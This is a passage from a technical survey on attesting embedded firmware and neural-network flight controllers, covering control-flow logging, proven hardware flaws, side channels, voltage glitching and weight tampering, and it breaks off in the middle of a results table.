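OAT, published in 2020, attests a complete operation of an embedded device. *SpecCFA* (Caulfield, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) describes how OAT shortens the log. OAT records one bit for an ordinary branch, showing whether the program jumped. On a 32-bit chip, a full address would take 32 times the space. OAT adds return addresses to a running hash and records full addresses only for jumps whose destination the program computes as it runs.

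This hash avoids C-FLAT's problem with billions of paths. The verifier follows the recorded bits through the program to work out which path ran and where each call should have returned, then computes only one hash. In the ten-line program, the bit 0 means that line 2 did not jump, and the hash should contain a single return to line 2.

OAT can also detect attacks on data, but De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues note that programmers have to annotate their code for this and that OAT needs relatively expensive trusted hardware.

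ARI, from 2023, applies OAT's logging only to the parts of a program that developers mark as mission-critical. It records when execution enters or leaves those parts and which branches it takes inside them. On the quadrotor, developers could mark the control loop and leave out the code that blinks the status lights. ARI also includes timing, because a correct motor command can be useless if it comes too late. The verifier gets no information about branches outside the marked parts, so developers have to choose those parts well.

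### Logs larger than the program

Loops can make a log far larger than the program. In tests by Caulfield and colleagues, one run of a 518-byte syringe-pump program produced 54,600 bytes of log, while a 6,474-byte GPS program produced 19,876.

SpecCFA uses this repetition to shorten the log. The verifier sends the device a list of branch sequences that are likely to occur often, each with a short symbol, and the device then replaces each occurrence of a sequence with its symbol. If the symbol 1 stands for the sequence A, B, D, G, the log A, B, D, G, A, C becomes 1, A, C. The verifier can restore the full log from the shortened one. The device authenticates the list and keeps it in protected memory, because an attacker who could redefine the symbols could disguise an illegal path as an expected one.

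With one expected sequence, SpecCFA cut the syringe pump's log by more than 92% and an ultrasonic sensor's by more than 97%. Programs with less repetition needed more sequences. Tyler and colleagues added two methods. One leaves out the part that neighbouring addresses share, and the other gives common values shorter codes. Combined with SpecCFA, these reduced logs by 91.5% to 99.7%.

The TrustZone version of SpecCFA shortens the log but takes longer to record each branch. On a 110 MHz chip, recording one branch took 4.4 µs without any expected sequences and 20.8 µs with eight. Even at 4.4 µs per branch, logging about 450 branches in one step would use up the quadrotor's whole 2 ms. SpecCFA's hardware version adds no delay but requires a modified chip.

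### Delivering the log

Compromised software can withhold a log that reveals an attack. The verifier will detect that the log is missing, which suggests a problem, but it will not be able to determine what happened. Control-flow auditing adds a guarantee that the log eventually arrives, as long as nobody permanently blocks the network.

ACFA, from 2023, does this with custom hardware. When the log's memory is full, the hardware interrupts the program and starts trusted code, which sends the log and waits for the verifier's reply. If the verifier finds an attack, the trusted code can shut the device down, erase its data memory or install new software. TRACES, from 2024, provides the same guarantees on ordinary chips with TrustZone. Both designs pause the program until the reply arrives.

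*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) presents a design called CARAMEL that reduces the waiting. It divides the log's memory into two halves and gives the trusted hardware its own serial link. When one half is full, trusted code authenticates it. The program then continues and fills the other half while the hardware sends the first. The program waits only if the second half fills before the verifier has replied.

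Lengert and colleagues ran four programs with a network delay of 100 ms per exchange. The table shows how much longer the programs took than they did with control-flow attestation that does not guarantee delivery.

| Design | Memory for the log | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|
| ACFA | 2 KB | 49–71% |
| CARAMEL | 2 KB | 25–41% |
| CARAMEL | 4 KB | 16–23% |

CARAMEL adds 541 look-up tables (4.5%) and 283 registers (17.2%) to a complete MSP430 microcontroller. These percentages are lower than they would be against APEX's baseline, because CARAMEL's baseline includes the chip's timers and communication circuits as well as the processor core.

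A 100 ms wait would make the quadrotor miss 50 control steps, so neither ACFA nor TRACES could safely audit its control loop in flight. CARAMEL could have the same problem. Its 115,200 bit-per-second serial link carries at most about 11.5 kB per second, or 23 bytes per control step, which is enough to log five branches if each entry holds two 16-bit addresses. A control loop with more branches per step would fill both halves of the memory and have to wait, unless a method such as SpecCFA shortened the log first.

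### Catching the attack on the chip

*RunPBA* (Cirne, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) needs no log because the processor checks the path itself. It uses PACBTI, an optional feature of recent Arm microcontrollers. When a function starts, the processor computes a 32-bit code from the return address and a secret key, and checks this code before the function returns. The processor also requires every jump to a computed address to land on an instruction marked as a permitted destination.

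In the ten-line program, the changed return address would no longer match its authentication code. The processor would raise a fault at line 10, before the motors started. With control-flow attestation, the verifier would learn of the attack only afterwards. RunPBA handles the fault in TrustZone's Secure World, where it stores the fault's location and stops the Non-Secure software. It also sets a bit in the lifecycle field of the device's PSA attestation token, so any verifier that already accepts these tokens can receive the warning.

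PACBTI slowed programs by an average of 1.1% in one set of benchmarks and 4.7% in another, though one test with very frequent function calls took 28% longer. Cirne and colleagues left out tests that ran faster with the feature on, attributing the speedups to the compiler. These figures are for PACBTI alone, measured on a real Cortex-M85 processor. RunPBA ran only in a simulator, because the development board did not yet support the Secure World software that RunPBA needs.

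The evidence is also less detailed than a log. The verifier learns that the processor caught a violation, but it cannot check a path that the processor accepted. The start of every function is a permitted destination, so an attacker who controls a computed jump may be able to call legitimate functions in a harmful order. Cirne and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data, such as the one on the battery limit. An attacker with enough privileges could turn PACBTI off and back on between two attestations without leaving a trace in the token.

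## Which assumptions do the guarantees rest on, and which have failed?

Attestation evidence supports a conclusion about a device only if several assumptions hold, and the verifier cannot check most of them from the evidence. The table lists these assumptions and what can happen if one is false.

| Assumption | What gets through if it is false |
|---|---|
| The device key is secret | Any computer that has the key can produce valid evidence, whatever the device is running |
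| The root of trust cannot change and has no bugs | Malware can obtain the key or make the device report the approved hash |
| The measurement covers all memory that matters | Altered code or data elsewhere controls the machine while the evidence matches |
| No attacker tampers with the hardware | An attacker can switch off memory protection, extract the key or wire the motors past the gate |
| The reference values are correct | The verifier accepts malicious, faulty or outdated firmware |
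| The approved code has no exploitable bugs | An attacker takes over the approved program without changing a measured byte |
| The verifier is honest and reachable | A dishonest verifier approves anything, and an unreachable one keeps intact machines idle |
| The cryptography outlasts the device | Anyone can forge evidence, verdicts or updates |

Some designs need fewer assumptions. Control-flow attestation, for example, relies less on the code being free of bugs, because it can reveal some attacks that exploit them. Software-only schemes need no key but rely on exact timing instead, and Castelluccia and colleagues broke several of them in 2009. Every design depends on correct reference values and an honest verifier.

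### What a machine-checked proof covers

A machine-checked proof shows that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues verified VRASED's hardware, its software and the combination of the two, so within the model nobody has to trust that the designers thought of every case. But the proof cannot show that the chip matches the model, or that the model includes everything a real attacker can do.

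In *Mind the Gap*, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022) looked for such differences in VRASED and in a version of Sancus whose protected modules can be interrupted. They ran the published hardware designs in a simulator that reproduces every clock cycle. They found more than 16 mismatches and omissions, and built many attacks, each of which broke a property the designers had proved.

Some attacks exploited simple programming errors. A more sophisticated attack used direct memory access (DMA), which competes with the processor for the same connection to memory. Small delays in the DMA transfers revealed when a protected program was using memory. The hardware blocked DMA from reading the program's data, but the model did not account for what an attacker could learn from the delays.

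Bognar and colleagues published patches but warn that these fix individual flaws and do not rule out others. RATA and APEX build on VRASED's code and rely on its security argument, so the same flaws may affect them.

VRASED's designers had trouble repairing one of the flaws, a timing leak in a check that a device can make before it answers a request. The check compares the request's authentication code with the correct one. The original version stopped at the first wrong byte, so the time it took revealed how many leading bytes were right. An attacker who could measure that time could find a 32-byte code one byte at a time, in at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses instead of up to 2²⁵⁶.

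The designers replaced the original comparison with one that does not stop at the first wrong byte. Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck found in *Wait a Cycle* (2025) that the new comparison's running time still depends on the bytes, and that an attacker would need even fewer guesses than before. RATA and the control-flow auditing design ACFA use the same code.

Van Dijck and colleagues also found that Sancus's hardware stops comparing at the first wrong 16-bit word. They exploited this to insert a forged message into a program built with the authentic execution framework, which is supposed to accept only messages from attested modules. In the framework's irrigation example, a forged message could be a false flood warning. They designed low-overhead fixes.

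In *Exceptions Prove the Rule* (2024), Busi, Degano and colleagues reported an error in their own pen-and-paper proof for Sancus. A well-timed interrupt, combined with a forbidden memory access, let an attacker distinguish two secrets that should have looked identical. They corrected the model and called for machine-checked proofs. Proof-checking software would have caught this error, because the theorem was false, but not the flaws in VRASED, whose hardware proofs were already machine-checked.

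The model can also be derived from the hardware. Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, wrote a tool that sends many sequences of instructions to the actual Sancus design and builds a model from its responses. The tool then checks whether interrupts let an attacker learn more than they could otherwise. It rediscovered all but one of the known mismatches in Sancus and found two new ones. Because it observes a limited number of runs, a clean result provides statistical confidence but not proof.

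### Protected memory in chips already on sale

Unlike research prototypes, chips in the field usually cannot be changed. *Intellectual Property Exposure* (Bognar, Magnus and colleagues, 2024) studies Intellectual Property Encapsulation (IPE), a feature that Texas Instruments has built into some MSP430 microcontrollers since 2014. IPE reserves a region of memory that only code inside the region can read or write, much as SMART reserves its key for the code in its ROM. Texas Instruments recommended IPE for storing cryptographic keys.

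The researchers bypassed this protection completely, using only software on the chip. Certain function calls could overwrite protected memory. IPE also lacked two rules that VRASED's monitor enforces, so other software could jump into the middle of the protected code, or interrupt it and read or change the values it was using.

Texas Instruments (2023) rated the function-call flaw 7.1 out of 10 for severity and listed three affected chip families. For existing chips, it suggested locking the interfaces used for debugging and loading software, and using the chip's memory protection unit to block writes to the region. It warned that these measures may limit what the protected code can do. Bognar and colleagues had proposed using the memory protection unit and wrote software that applies this defence automatically with little loss of speed.

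The company considers the other flaws out of scope because, in its view, IPE is meant to prevent direct reading of protected memory, not to stop an attacker from inferring its contents. Bognar and colleagues reply that their attacks make indirect disclosure practical. The distinction hardly matters for attestation, because a stolen key produces valid evidence however the attacker obtained it. In 2025 Bognar and Van Bulck published openIPE, an open design compatible with IPE that researchers can use to test hardware improvements.

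Read-only memory does not guarantee a sound root of trust either. In November 2023 Texas Instruments disclosed that attackers could bypass memory protection by using the secure ROM in several of its C2000 chips, which are used for real-time control, including motor control. The ROM in a finished chip cannot be rewritten, so the company advises keeping attackers' code off the chip. A bug in the ROM code of an attestation design would be just as permanent.

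### Keys that leak through timing

TrustZone-M prevents Non-Secure software from reading the Secure World's memory, but Non-Secure software can still interrupt the Secure World. *M-Step* (Rodrigues, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) used a timer to interrupt the Secure World after each instruction. The timing of these interruptions revealed which path the secure code was taking. The attack recovered complete private keys for RSA, a common signature and encryption method, from a single run.

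The attack also relied on flaws in Mbed TLS, a cryptographic library widely used on microcontrollers. The maintainers' advisory, *Side channel in RSA key generation and operations* (2025), lists all versions up to 3.6.4 as affected. It says elliptic-curve cryptography, which small devices commonly use for attestation, was safe from this flaw.

A different flaw did affect elliptic-curve keys. According to the July 2026 advisory *Side channel leak in ECC optimized modp*, a privileged attacker on the same device could use it to recover long-term keys in every version up to 3.6.6. A manufacturer that had installed version 3.6.5 to fix the RSA flaw therefore had to update again. Updating stops the leak, but the manufacturer also has to replace any stolen key, which may be impossible if the key is fixed in the chip.

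Computing reported that Arm said an earlier timing attack on TrustZone-M chips did not represent a failure of the architecture's protections. On that view, developers of Secure World software must make sure that its timing does not depend on secrets.

### Two processors that share memory

Some microcontrollers contain several processors, often one for the application and one for the radio, each with its own firmware. Attestation may cover only one of them. *Pitfalls for Security Isolation in Multi-CPU Systems* (Hoffmann and Tippenhauer, 2026) examines what an attacker who controls one processor can do to another. Hoffmann and Tippenhauer assessed 11 chip families from five manufacturers and judged six of the families vulnerable to at least one of four types of attack.

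One weakness is that a memory protection unit, the circuit that keeps software away from certain addresses, restricts only its own processor. If the application processor uses its unit to protect a secret in shared memory, an attacker on the radio processor can switch off the radio processor's unit and read the secret. In other attacks, the attacker changes a message after the other processor has checked it, changes the settings of a shared device before the other processor uses it, or uses a DMA circuit to copy data from memory that the attacker's processor cannot reach.

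All four types of attack worked on a board with an STM32H755 chip. Its manufacturer, STMicroelectronics, had stated that one processor in its dual-core products can be secure while the other is not. After the report, the company issued an advisory and a patch for the radio software on another chip, the STM32WB55.

Hoffmann and Tippenhauer also analysed firmware from Samsung's Galaxy Ring, a health tracker with an nRF5340 chip. On a development board with an equivalent setup, the radio processor could read the application processor's protected data and redirect its program. The nRF5340 is not among the six vulnerable families because it has hardware that can restrict each processor's access to shared memory, but the software in the experiment relied on the separate memory protection units instead. Samsung sent a generic acknowledgement of the report and had not replied further.

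Software changes can reduce these risks, but Hoffmann and Tippenhauer conclude that only new hardware removes them. On a quadrotor with a vulnerable chip, the flight firmware could match its reference value while a compromised radio processor changed the altitude estimate. Measuring the radio firmware too would help, but an attacker could still exploit a bug in that firmware after the check. RATA's record of changes would have to cover writes by both processors.

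### An attacker who holds the device

Academic designs for small devices usually exclude physical attacks. This is more reasonable for a server in a locked room than for a drone that may land in a stranger's field or a valve on a remote pipeline that nobody visits for months. Someone can take the drone or valve away, tamper with it, and return it later.

In *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!*, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi (2023) measured how long such an attack could take. A brief, precisely timed drop in a chip's supply voltage can make the processor skip the instruction that turns on a protection, so the protection stays off. The researchers defeated TrustZone-M on four microcontrollers from NXP, STMicroelectronics and Atmel, including the NXP chips, which store a critical setting twice so that skipping a single instruction is not enough.

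Full access to an NXP chip required four coordinated faults in one run. About three attempts in a million succeeded, and a million attempts took 36 hours, so an attacker would succeed about once every 12 hours. The paper also gives a success rate ten times lower, which is inconsistent with the timing it reports. After a successful attack, Non-Secure software could read everything in the Secure World's memory, including any attestation key stored there.

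Finding the right timing took another 3.5 to 14 hours, but an attacker could do this beforehand on another chip of the same type. If each attempt has the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in t hours is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/12)

This gives 8% after one hour, 39% after six hours and 86% after a day. These figures are based on attacks with laboratory equipment on a known target, so an attack in the field might take longer. Even so, an operator who loses contact with a drone for an afternoon has reason to replace its key before trusting its evidence again.

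NXP acknowledged the findings and began working with the researchers on a patch. Saß and colleagues propose adding a short random delay before each critical instruction, so that an attacker cannot know when to cause the fault. They estimate that delays of 0 to 9 clock cycles make two coordinated faults 100 times less likely to succeed, a factor of ten for each fault. If that factor applied to all four faults, the average time to success would rise from 12 hours to 120,000 hours, or nearly 14 years.

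An attacker with physical access also has simpler options than stealing the key, such as turning a valve by hand or connecting a drone's motors to another controller. Stealing the key matters because the attacker can then, for example, report to the control room that an open valve is closed.

### Bugs in approved code

Most attacks do not require physical access to the device. *SoK*, a survey of the security of Arm's Cortex-M processors, analysed 1,797 firmware images from real products and found that most made little use of the chips' security features. The attack on DICE described earlier needed only a single memory bug in approved firmware.

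AI systems are changing how quickly people find such bugs and how much it costs to prove that code has none. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Language models can now do part of such work at lower cost. Separate software checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

Making proofs easier to produce could strengthen one of attestation's weakest assumptions. In the ten-line program from the previous section, an attempt to prove memory safety would fail at line 8, which copies a message without checking its length. The developer could fix the line before anyone approved the firmware. But a proof about one library does not cover the firmware around it, which also has to handle interrupts and run for as long as the aircraft is on. Proofs about code also do not prevent voltage faults or attacks from another processor.

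Attackers can use the same systems to search old firmware for bugs. A manufacturer can have new firmware verified before release, but devices in the field stay vulnerable until they are updated. Operators who update their drones every week will probably benefit from both changes. A valve updated once in ten years is more likely to become less secure, because attackers' tools will improve while its firmware stays the same.

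### Who decides what counts as approved software?

Reference values usually come from whoever builds the software. The IETF's attestation architecture separates this role from that of the verifier's owner, who sets the rules for accepting evidence. The relying party's owner then decides what to do with the verdict.

Several organisations may contribute to the quadrotor's firmware. The chip maker supplies the boot ROM and perhaps the radio software, one team writes the flight code, and another trains the network. The drone's manufacturer combines these parts and publishes the hash. The operator can test the combined firmware but must rely on the suppliers for anything it cannot inspect.

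Hoffmann and Tippenhauer give two examples of chips whose radio software the operator cannot check. The STM32WB55's radio processor runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and Nordic Semiconductor supplies the nRF5340's radio software without its source code. A matching hash confirms that the device has the supplier's version, but not what that version does. When the source code is available, a second organisation can compile it and compare the hashes, provided that the build always produces identical bytes.

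If an attacker adds malware to the firmware on the manufacturer's build computer before anyone computes the reference value, every infected drone will pass attestation. A compromised verifier can also let infected drones pass, because it can approve any firmware. Requiring approval from two independent verifiers would reduce the risk from a compromised verifier, but the drone would then need to reach both before take-off.

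Correct reference values can also become unsafe. A firmware image with Mbed TLS 3.6.5 might have deserved approval in October 2025 but not after the July 2026 advisory, if it used the affected functions. If the verifier withdraws the old value, drones with that image cannot take off until someone updates them. If the verifier keeps accepting it, those drones will pass attestation despite a known flaw in their firmware. Someone outside the protocol has to choose between these risks.

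### Devices that outlive their cryptography

An industrial valve may stay in service for 20 years, and a sufficiently large quantum computer built in that time could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in common use today. It would weaken message authentication codes much less, since guessing a 256-bit key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. VRASED's evidence, which relies on such a code, would therefore remain secure, but an attacker could forge PSA tokens and DICE certificates that use today's usual signatures.

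The manufacturer can change a DICE device's signature method by replacing L0, the boot program that creates the signing keys, because the ROM code uses only hashes and HMACs. After any change to L0, the manufacturer has to register every device again. When changing the signature method, it must do this before anyone can forge the old signatures, because it relies on them to tell its own devices from impostors.

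## Which parts of a learned controller does attestation cover?

The network on a flight controller depends on other code to prepare its inputs, do its arithmetic and turn its outputs into motor commands. A fault in that code can crash the aircraft as easily as a bad weight can. Whether attestation reveals a change depends on where the device stores the changed part.

### What a deployed network consists of

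The neural mode that Hegre and colleagues added to the PX4 autopilot is a convenient example, because its code and documentation are public. It has six parts:

- The inference library is general code that can run many different networks. PX4 uses a library called TensorFlow Lite Micro. According to PX4's *TensorFlow Lite Micro (TFLM)*, this network needs only three of its operations.
- The structure is the number, size and order of the layers. Here, 15 inputs pass through hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons to four outputs.
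- The weights, together with the constants that the neurons add, come to 3,236 trained numbers, or about 13 kB at four bytes each.
- The input scaling puts sensor data into the form that the network saw in training. PX4 measures positions along axes that point north, east and down, but the training simulator used east, north and up. Without the conversion, the network would confuse up with down.
- The output scaling turns the network's four motor forces into the commands that PX4 expects, and limits keep those commands within the motors' range.
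- The working memory holds the inputs and intermediate results, and in some networks also information carried over from earlier steps.

PX4's *Neural Networks* reports that the whole module takes up roughly 50 KB of permanent memory. The trained parameters therefore account for only about a quarter of it.

### Weights inside and outside the firmware

A conversion program turns the trained network into an array of numbers in a C++ source file, and the developer compiles it into the firmware. The library, the network's structure and weights, and the scaling code then form a single image, and one hash covers them all.

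The hash does not cover settings that PX4 stores separately so that users can adjust them without rebuilding the firmware. One is a thrust coefficient in the output scaling, which users can lower if the aircraft responds too weakly. The proposal that SindreMHegre (2025) submitted to PX4's developers also lists the minimum and maximum motor speeds as settings. An attacker who changed the coefficient would change the thrust that every command produces, but the firmware would still match its reference value. To rule this out, a verifier also needs a measurement of the settings.

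A matching hash also does not show which controller is flying. The neural mode is one of several flight modes, and PX4's *Neural Network Module* explains how a pilot can assign it to a switch on the remote control. Without changing the firmware, Hegre and colleagues took off with PX4's conventional controller, switched to the network in the air and switched back to land.

PX4 has another neural module, which runs the RAPTOR network that flew ten different quadrotors. According to PX4's *Neural Network Control*, the neural mode's weights are part of the firmware, whereas the RAPTOR module loads its weights from a memory card. Eschmann and colleagues present this as a convenience, since a developer can upload a newly trained network over the drone's data link without replacing the firmware. But an attacker who can upload a file can also replace the network, and the firmware hash will not change.

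The firmware could also measure the weights file by hashing the weights after loading them into working memory and adding the result to its evidence, much as each layer in DICE measures the next. If it instead hashed the file on the card and then read it again to load it, someone could swap the file between the two reads. The 2,084 parameters take up only about 8.3 kB, so hashing them would be quick.

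RAPTOR's working memory is harder to check because it changes at every control step and so has no reference value. It consists of 16 numbers that the network carries from one step to the next, which let it adapt to the aircraft it is flying. Eschmann and colleagues found that a linear formula could estimate the aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio from these numbers, accounting for 95% of the variation between simulated aircraft. Malware that overwrote the numbers could make the approved network respond as if it were flying a much heavier or lighter aircraft.

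The table shows what a hash of the firmware covers in each arrangement.

| Part | Weights compiled in | Weights in a separate file |
|---|---|---|
| Inference library | Yes | Yes |
| Network structure | Yes | Only if the firmware fixes it |
| Weights | Yes | No |
| Input and output scaling code | Yes | Yes |
| Adjustable settings | No | No |
| Working memory | No | No |
| Choice of flight mode | No | No |

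### Running a network between two worlds

A proof of execution could show that the approved network, and not some other controller, produced a given output. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) builds such a proof for neural networks on an ordinary chip with TrustZone-M. It is meant for licensed networks, where the company that trained the network may want to hide the weights from the device's owner, while anyone who relies on the results wants evidence that they are genuine.

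Running the network in the Secure World would serve both purposes, but the development board has only 64 KB of secure working memory, and the test network, a ResNet image classifier, takes up 76 KB. The Secure World would also have to contain 34,865 lines of code, most from a library for neural-network arithmetic, and a bug in any of those lines could expose the device's keys.

VECODI instead creates a third environment, called Shangri-La, whose privileges lie between those of the two worlds. It uses ordinary Non-Secure memory, which the Secure World reclassifies as Secure while the network is idle so that other software cannot touch it. The memory becomes Non-Secure again when the network runs, so a bug in the inference code can't reach the Secure World. Malware cannot interfere during the run because interrupts are off and the chip has only one processor core. PEARTS moves a function between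 the worlds in a similar way but allows interruptions.

The life of a protected network consists of five calls to the Secure World:

1. Provision stores a hash that identifies the network and its code, the key that decrypts the secret weights, and the provider's public key. Only a trusted party can make this call, for example at the factory.
2. Authorize names a user and sets how many inferences that user may run. The provider must sign this permission.
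3. Create hashes the code and data in ordinary memory and compares the result with the stored hash. If they match, it marks the region as Secure and decrypts the secret weights into it.
4. Execute checks the user's signed request and the number of inferences already used. It turns interrupts off, makes the region Non-Secure and runs the function. Afterwards it erases the function's temporary data, makes the region Secure again and turns interrupts back on.
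5. Destroy erases the secret weights and returns the memory to other software.

The limit in the second call is meant to stop users from reconstructing the network by asking it many questions. If the user wants a proof, the Secure World ends the fourth call by computing

T = Sign(sk, F ‖ u ‖ D ‖ I ‖ O ‖ pk)

Here sk is the device's private key and F is the function's code, including the sensor driver and the inference library. The counter u identifies the run, D identifies the network, I is any public setting passed to the function, O is the output and pk is the provider's public key. If T passes verification, it shows that this device ran this code with this network from start to finish and got O.

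The formula does not include the sensor reading. The function reads the sensor itself, so the proof establishes that the reading came through the approved driver, but the verifier never receives it. This protects privacy if the sensor is a camera in somebody's home. On the quadrotor it would be a disadvantage, because the verifier cannot judge whether the four thrusts were sensible without knowing the aircraft's position and speed. The function could return its inputs as part of its output O, and a verifier with a copy of the weights could then repeat the calculation.

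### What the tests of VECODI measured

Kiri and colleagues ran VECODI on a 110 MHz Cortex-M33. They encrypted only the last three layers of the ResNet, which make up about half of its 76 KB. An attacker can read the unencrypted layers but cannot change them unnoticed before the network starts, because the hash covers all the layers.

VECODI adds 1,523 lines of code to the Secure World whatever network the device runs, about 4% of what the conventional design would need. The count excludes Provision, one of the five calls. It also excludes Trusted Firmware-M, the existing Secure World software that VECODI extends and that the device must also trust.

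| Operation | Time | Equivalent number of 2 ms control steps |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize | 457.03 ms | 229 |
| Create | 76.57 ms | 38 |
| Execute, without a proof | 1,161.76 ms | 581 |
| Signing the proof | 230.38 ms | 115 |
| Destroy | 2.64 ms | 1.3 |

The same inference took 1,160.93 ms without the protection, so VECODI added 0.83 ms, or 0.07%. The comparison ran in the Non-Secure World because the conventional design did not fit in secure memory.

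Kiri and colleagues tried several attacks on the protection, once each. Ordinary software tried to read the secret weights and to overwrite the protected code, and the hardware blocked both attempts. The Secure World also rejected a repeated request, a request beyond the user's limit and a request with a forged network identifier. These tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they are much weaker evidence than the machine-checked proofs for VRASED and APEX. The design also assumes that the Secure World has no bugs, and it excludes side channels and voltage faults, both of which other researchers have used against TrustZone-M.

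A flying quadrotor could not spare the processor for 581 steps. Much of that time probably goes to checking a signature rather than running the network. Authorize does little except check one signature, and it took 457 ms. Execute also has to check one, which would leave about 700 ms for the ResNet. That is still 350 steps, with interrupts off for nearly all of them.

The quadrotor's own network is far smaller. The largest policy timed by Cao and colleagues would need about 0.3 ms at 110 MHz, so public-key signatures would take more than 2,000 times as long as the inference they protect. Kiri and colleagues describe a variant that uses shared keys instead. In SA4P, checking a message authentication code took 0.05 ms on a 110 MHz chip of the same type. A proven inference would take about 1.2 ms if it used two such codes, one to check the request and one to authenticate the result, and VECODI's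 0.83 ms stayed the same. That would leave 0.8 ms of a 2 ms step for everything else, but nobody has tried it. Every verifier would also hold a key it could use to forge proofs, so Kiri and colleagues suggest that only the provider should verify them.

Flight control would need other changes. VECODI's protected function cannot use interrupts, so it would have to check the sensors repeatedly for data. A quadrotor's network also takes its inputs from an estimator, a program that combines many past sensor readings into a position and speed. Unless the protected function included the estimator, malware could feed the network a false position and obtain a valid proof for the result.

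Kiri and colleagues suggest that one proof could cover a batch of inferences, with the function collecting all the sensor readings first. This would suit a camera that classifies images but not a controller, because each command a controller issues affects its next reading. To cover several inferences with one proof, a controller would have to sense, compute and act repeatedly within one protected run, and nothing else on the chip could respond during that run.

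### The same path for any weights

The order in which a network's instructions run, which control-flow attestation records, has almost nothing to do with the weights. A layer of a typical network works like this:

```
for each neuron i in the layer
    sum = constant[i]
    for each input j
        sum = sum + weight[i][j] × input[j]
    if sum < 0, set sum to 0
    output[i] = sum
```

The size of each layer determines how often its loops repeat. A network with twelve inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and four outputs goes through the inner loop 12 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 4 = 1,536 times, whether its weights are trained or random. The almost constant inference times that Cao and colleagues measured are consistent with this.

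Execution can take different paths only at the line that replaces negative sums with zero. If the compiler turns that line into a branch, the log contains one extra bit for each of the 64 hidden neurons. Different weights may change some of these bits, but so may different inputs to the network, such as those caused by a gust of wind. To tell which caused the change, the verifier would need the inputs, and with those it could recompute the output directly.

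Output layers often leave out this line, which sets negative values to zero, because a command may need to be negative. An attacker could then reverse the sign of every weight in the last layer, turning a command to tilt left into a command to tilt right, without changing any entry in the control-flow log.

Recording the log also takes a long time for the little information it contains. SpecCFA's TrustZone version needed 4.4 µs per branch without any expected sequences. At that rate, recording 1,536 repetitions would take 6.8 ms, more than three control steps. SpecCFA could shorten the log to a few symbols, but only because the verifier can predict nearly all of it.

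Control-flow evidence is still useful for the code around the network. It would reveal an attack that skipped the output limits or the inference.

### A log of every weight

Data-flow attestation has to log more for a neural network if the network's weights count as inputs. *DIALED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2021) treats everything a program reads from outside its stack, the area that holds its local variables, as input. An array of weights in program memory is outside the stack. The tool adds a check to every instruction that reads from memory, but the check only compares the address with the limits of the stack and makes no exception for constants. DIALED would therefore log every weight each time the network used it.

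RAPTOR's network is a good size for a calculation. Its 2,084 parameters include 1,952 weights that multiply an input or an intermediate result:

22 × 16 + 6 × 16 × 16 + 16 × 4 = 1,952

The terms stand for the first layer, the recurrent layer that carries information between steps, and the output layer. For each multiplication, the program reads a weight and the number that the weight multiplies. That number also goes into the log if the inference library stores intermediate results outside the stack. DIALED's companion, Tiny-CFA, adds a two-byte entry each time a loop repeats.

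| Logged for one inference | Size |
|---|---|
| Weights and constants, 4 bytes each | 8.3 kB |
| Inputs and intermediate results, if outside the stack | 7.8 kB |
| Loop repetitions, 2 bytes each | 3.9 kB |
| Total | 20.0 kB |

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues designed DIALED for devices with 4 to 16 KB of data memory. Logging the weights alone would overflow the smallest of these memories in one inference and the largest in two. At 500 inferences per second, this would produce about 4.2 MB of log per second, roughly 360 times what the 115,200 bit-per-second link in CARAMEL can carry. Storing each weight in one byte instead of four would cut this to about 1 MB per second, still far more than the link can carry.

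Nearly all of this data is redundant, because the verifier already has the weights and needs only to confirm that the device used the same ones. If the developer placed the weights inside the memory region that APEX measures along with the function's code, the proof of execution would cover them, and DIALED could safely leave them out of its log. The log would then need only the 22 numbers that enter the network, or 88 bytes per step and 44 kB per second. If the verifier also had the network's initial state, it could recompute everything that followed.

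This modified DIALED does not exist yet, and its 44 kB per second would still be about four times what the serial link can carry. A drone could instead store the log on a memory card and deliver it after landing. A ten-minute flight would produce about 26 MB, which is too much to store on the microcontroller itself.

### When a bit flips

Weights can change without any software writing to them. An electromagnetic pulse or a disturbance in the supply voltage can turn a stored 0 into a 1, and attackers can cause such faults deliberately.

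The effect depends on which bit flips. Suppose a weight of 5 occupies one byte, 00000101. If the last bit flips, the weight becomes 4, which may make no noticeable difference. If the first bit flips, it becomes −123 under the usual encoding of signed numbers. Four-byte floating-point numbers are even more vulnerable, since flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An attacker who knows the network can pick the few bits that do the most damage, a method called the Bit-Flip Attack.

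A fresh hash of the weights, which takes about 7 ms for the 7,096-byte policy, reveals any flipped bit. Methods that avoid a fresh hash can miss the change. RATA's quick check looks at the last write to memory, so it would pass after a voltage fault, which flips bits without a write. VECODI checks the weights when it creates the protected environment, and later proofs rely on that check. If a bit in the decrypted copy flipped afterwards, it would affect the output, but the proof would still match the approved network.

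The hash also has to cover the copy of the weights that the network uses. If the firmware loads the weights from a memory card, hashing the card will not reveal a fault in working memory.

### Checking weights by their power use

A customer who licenses a network may have no access to its weights and no reason to trust its supplier. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) checks such a network from outside by measuring the chip's power draw. Different weights produce different intermediate results, which slightly change the power draw.

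Before deployment, a customer using Michscan runs the network 500 times on one fixed input while it is known to be intact, and records the power use of each run. A filter removes most of the noise. One recording becomes the template, and the similarity of the other 499 to it shows how much intact runs normally vary. To check the network later, the customer runs the same input a few more times and applies a statistical test to determine whether the new recordings resemble the template as closely as the old ones did. Michscan raises an alarm if the probability of such a difference arising by chance is below 1 in 100,000.

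Paul and Zuzak tested four small networks on a Cortex-M4. They altered each network with three attacks, making 100 versions per attack. Trojan attacks retrained the network to misbehave on inputs with a hidden trigger. Poisoning retrained the last layer with wrong labels, and the Bit-Flip Attack changed four weights in that layer. The table shows the share of correct verdicts and its range across the four networks.

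| Network | 3 recordings | 5 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 59–84% | 100% |
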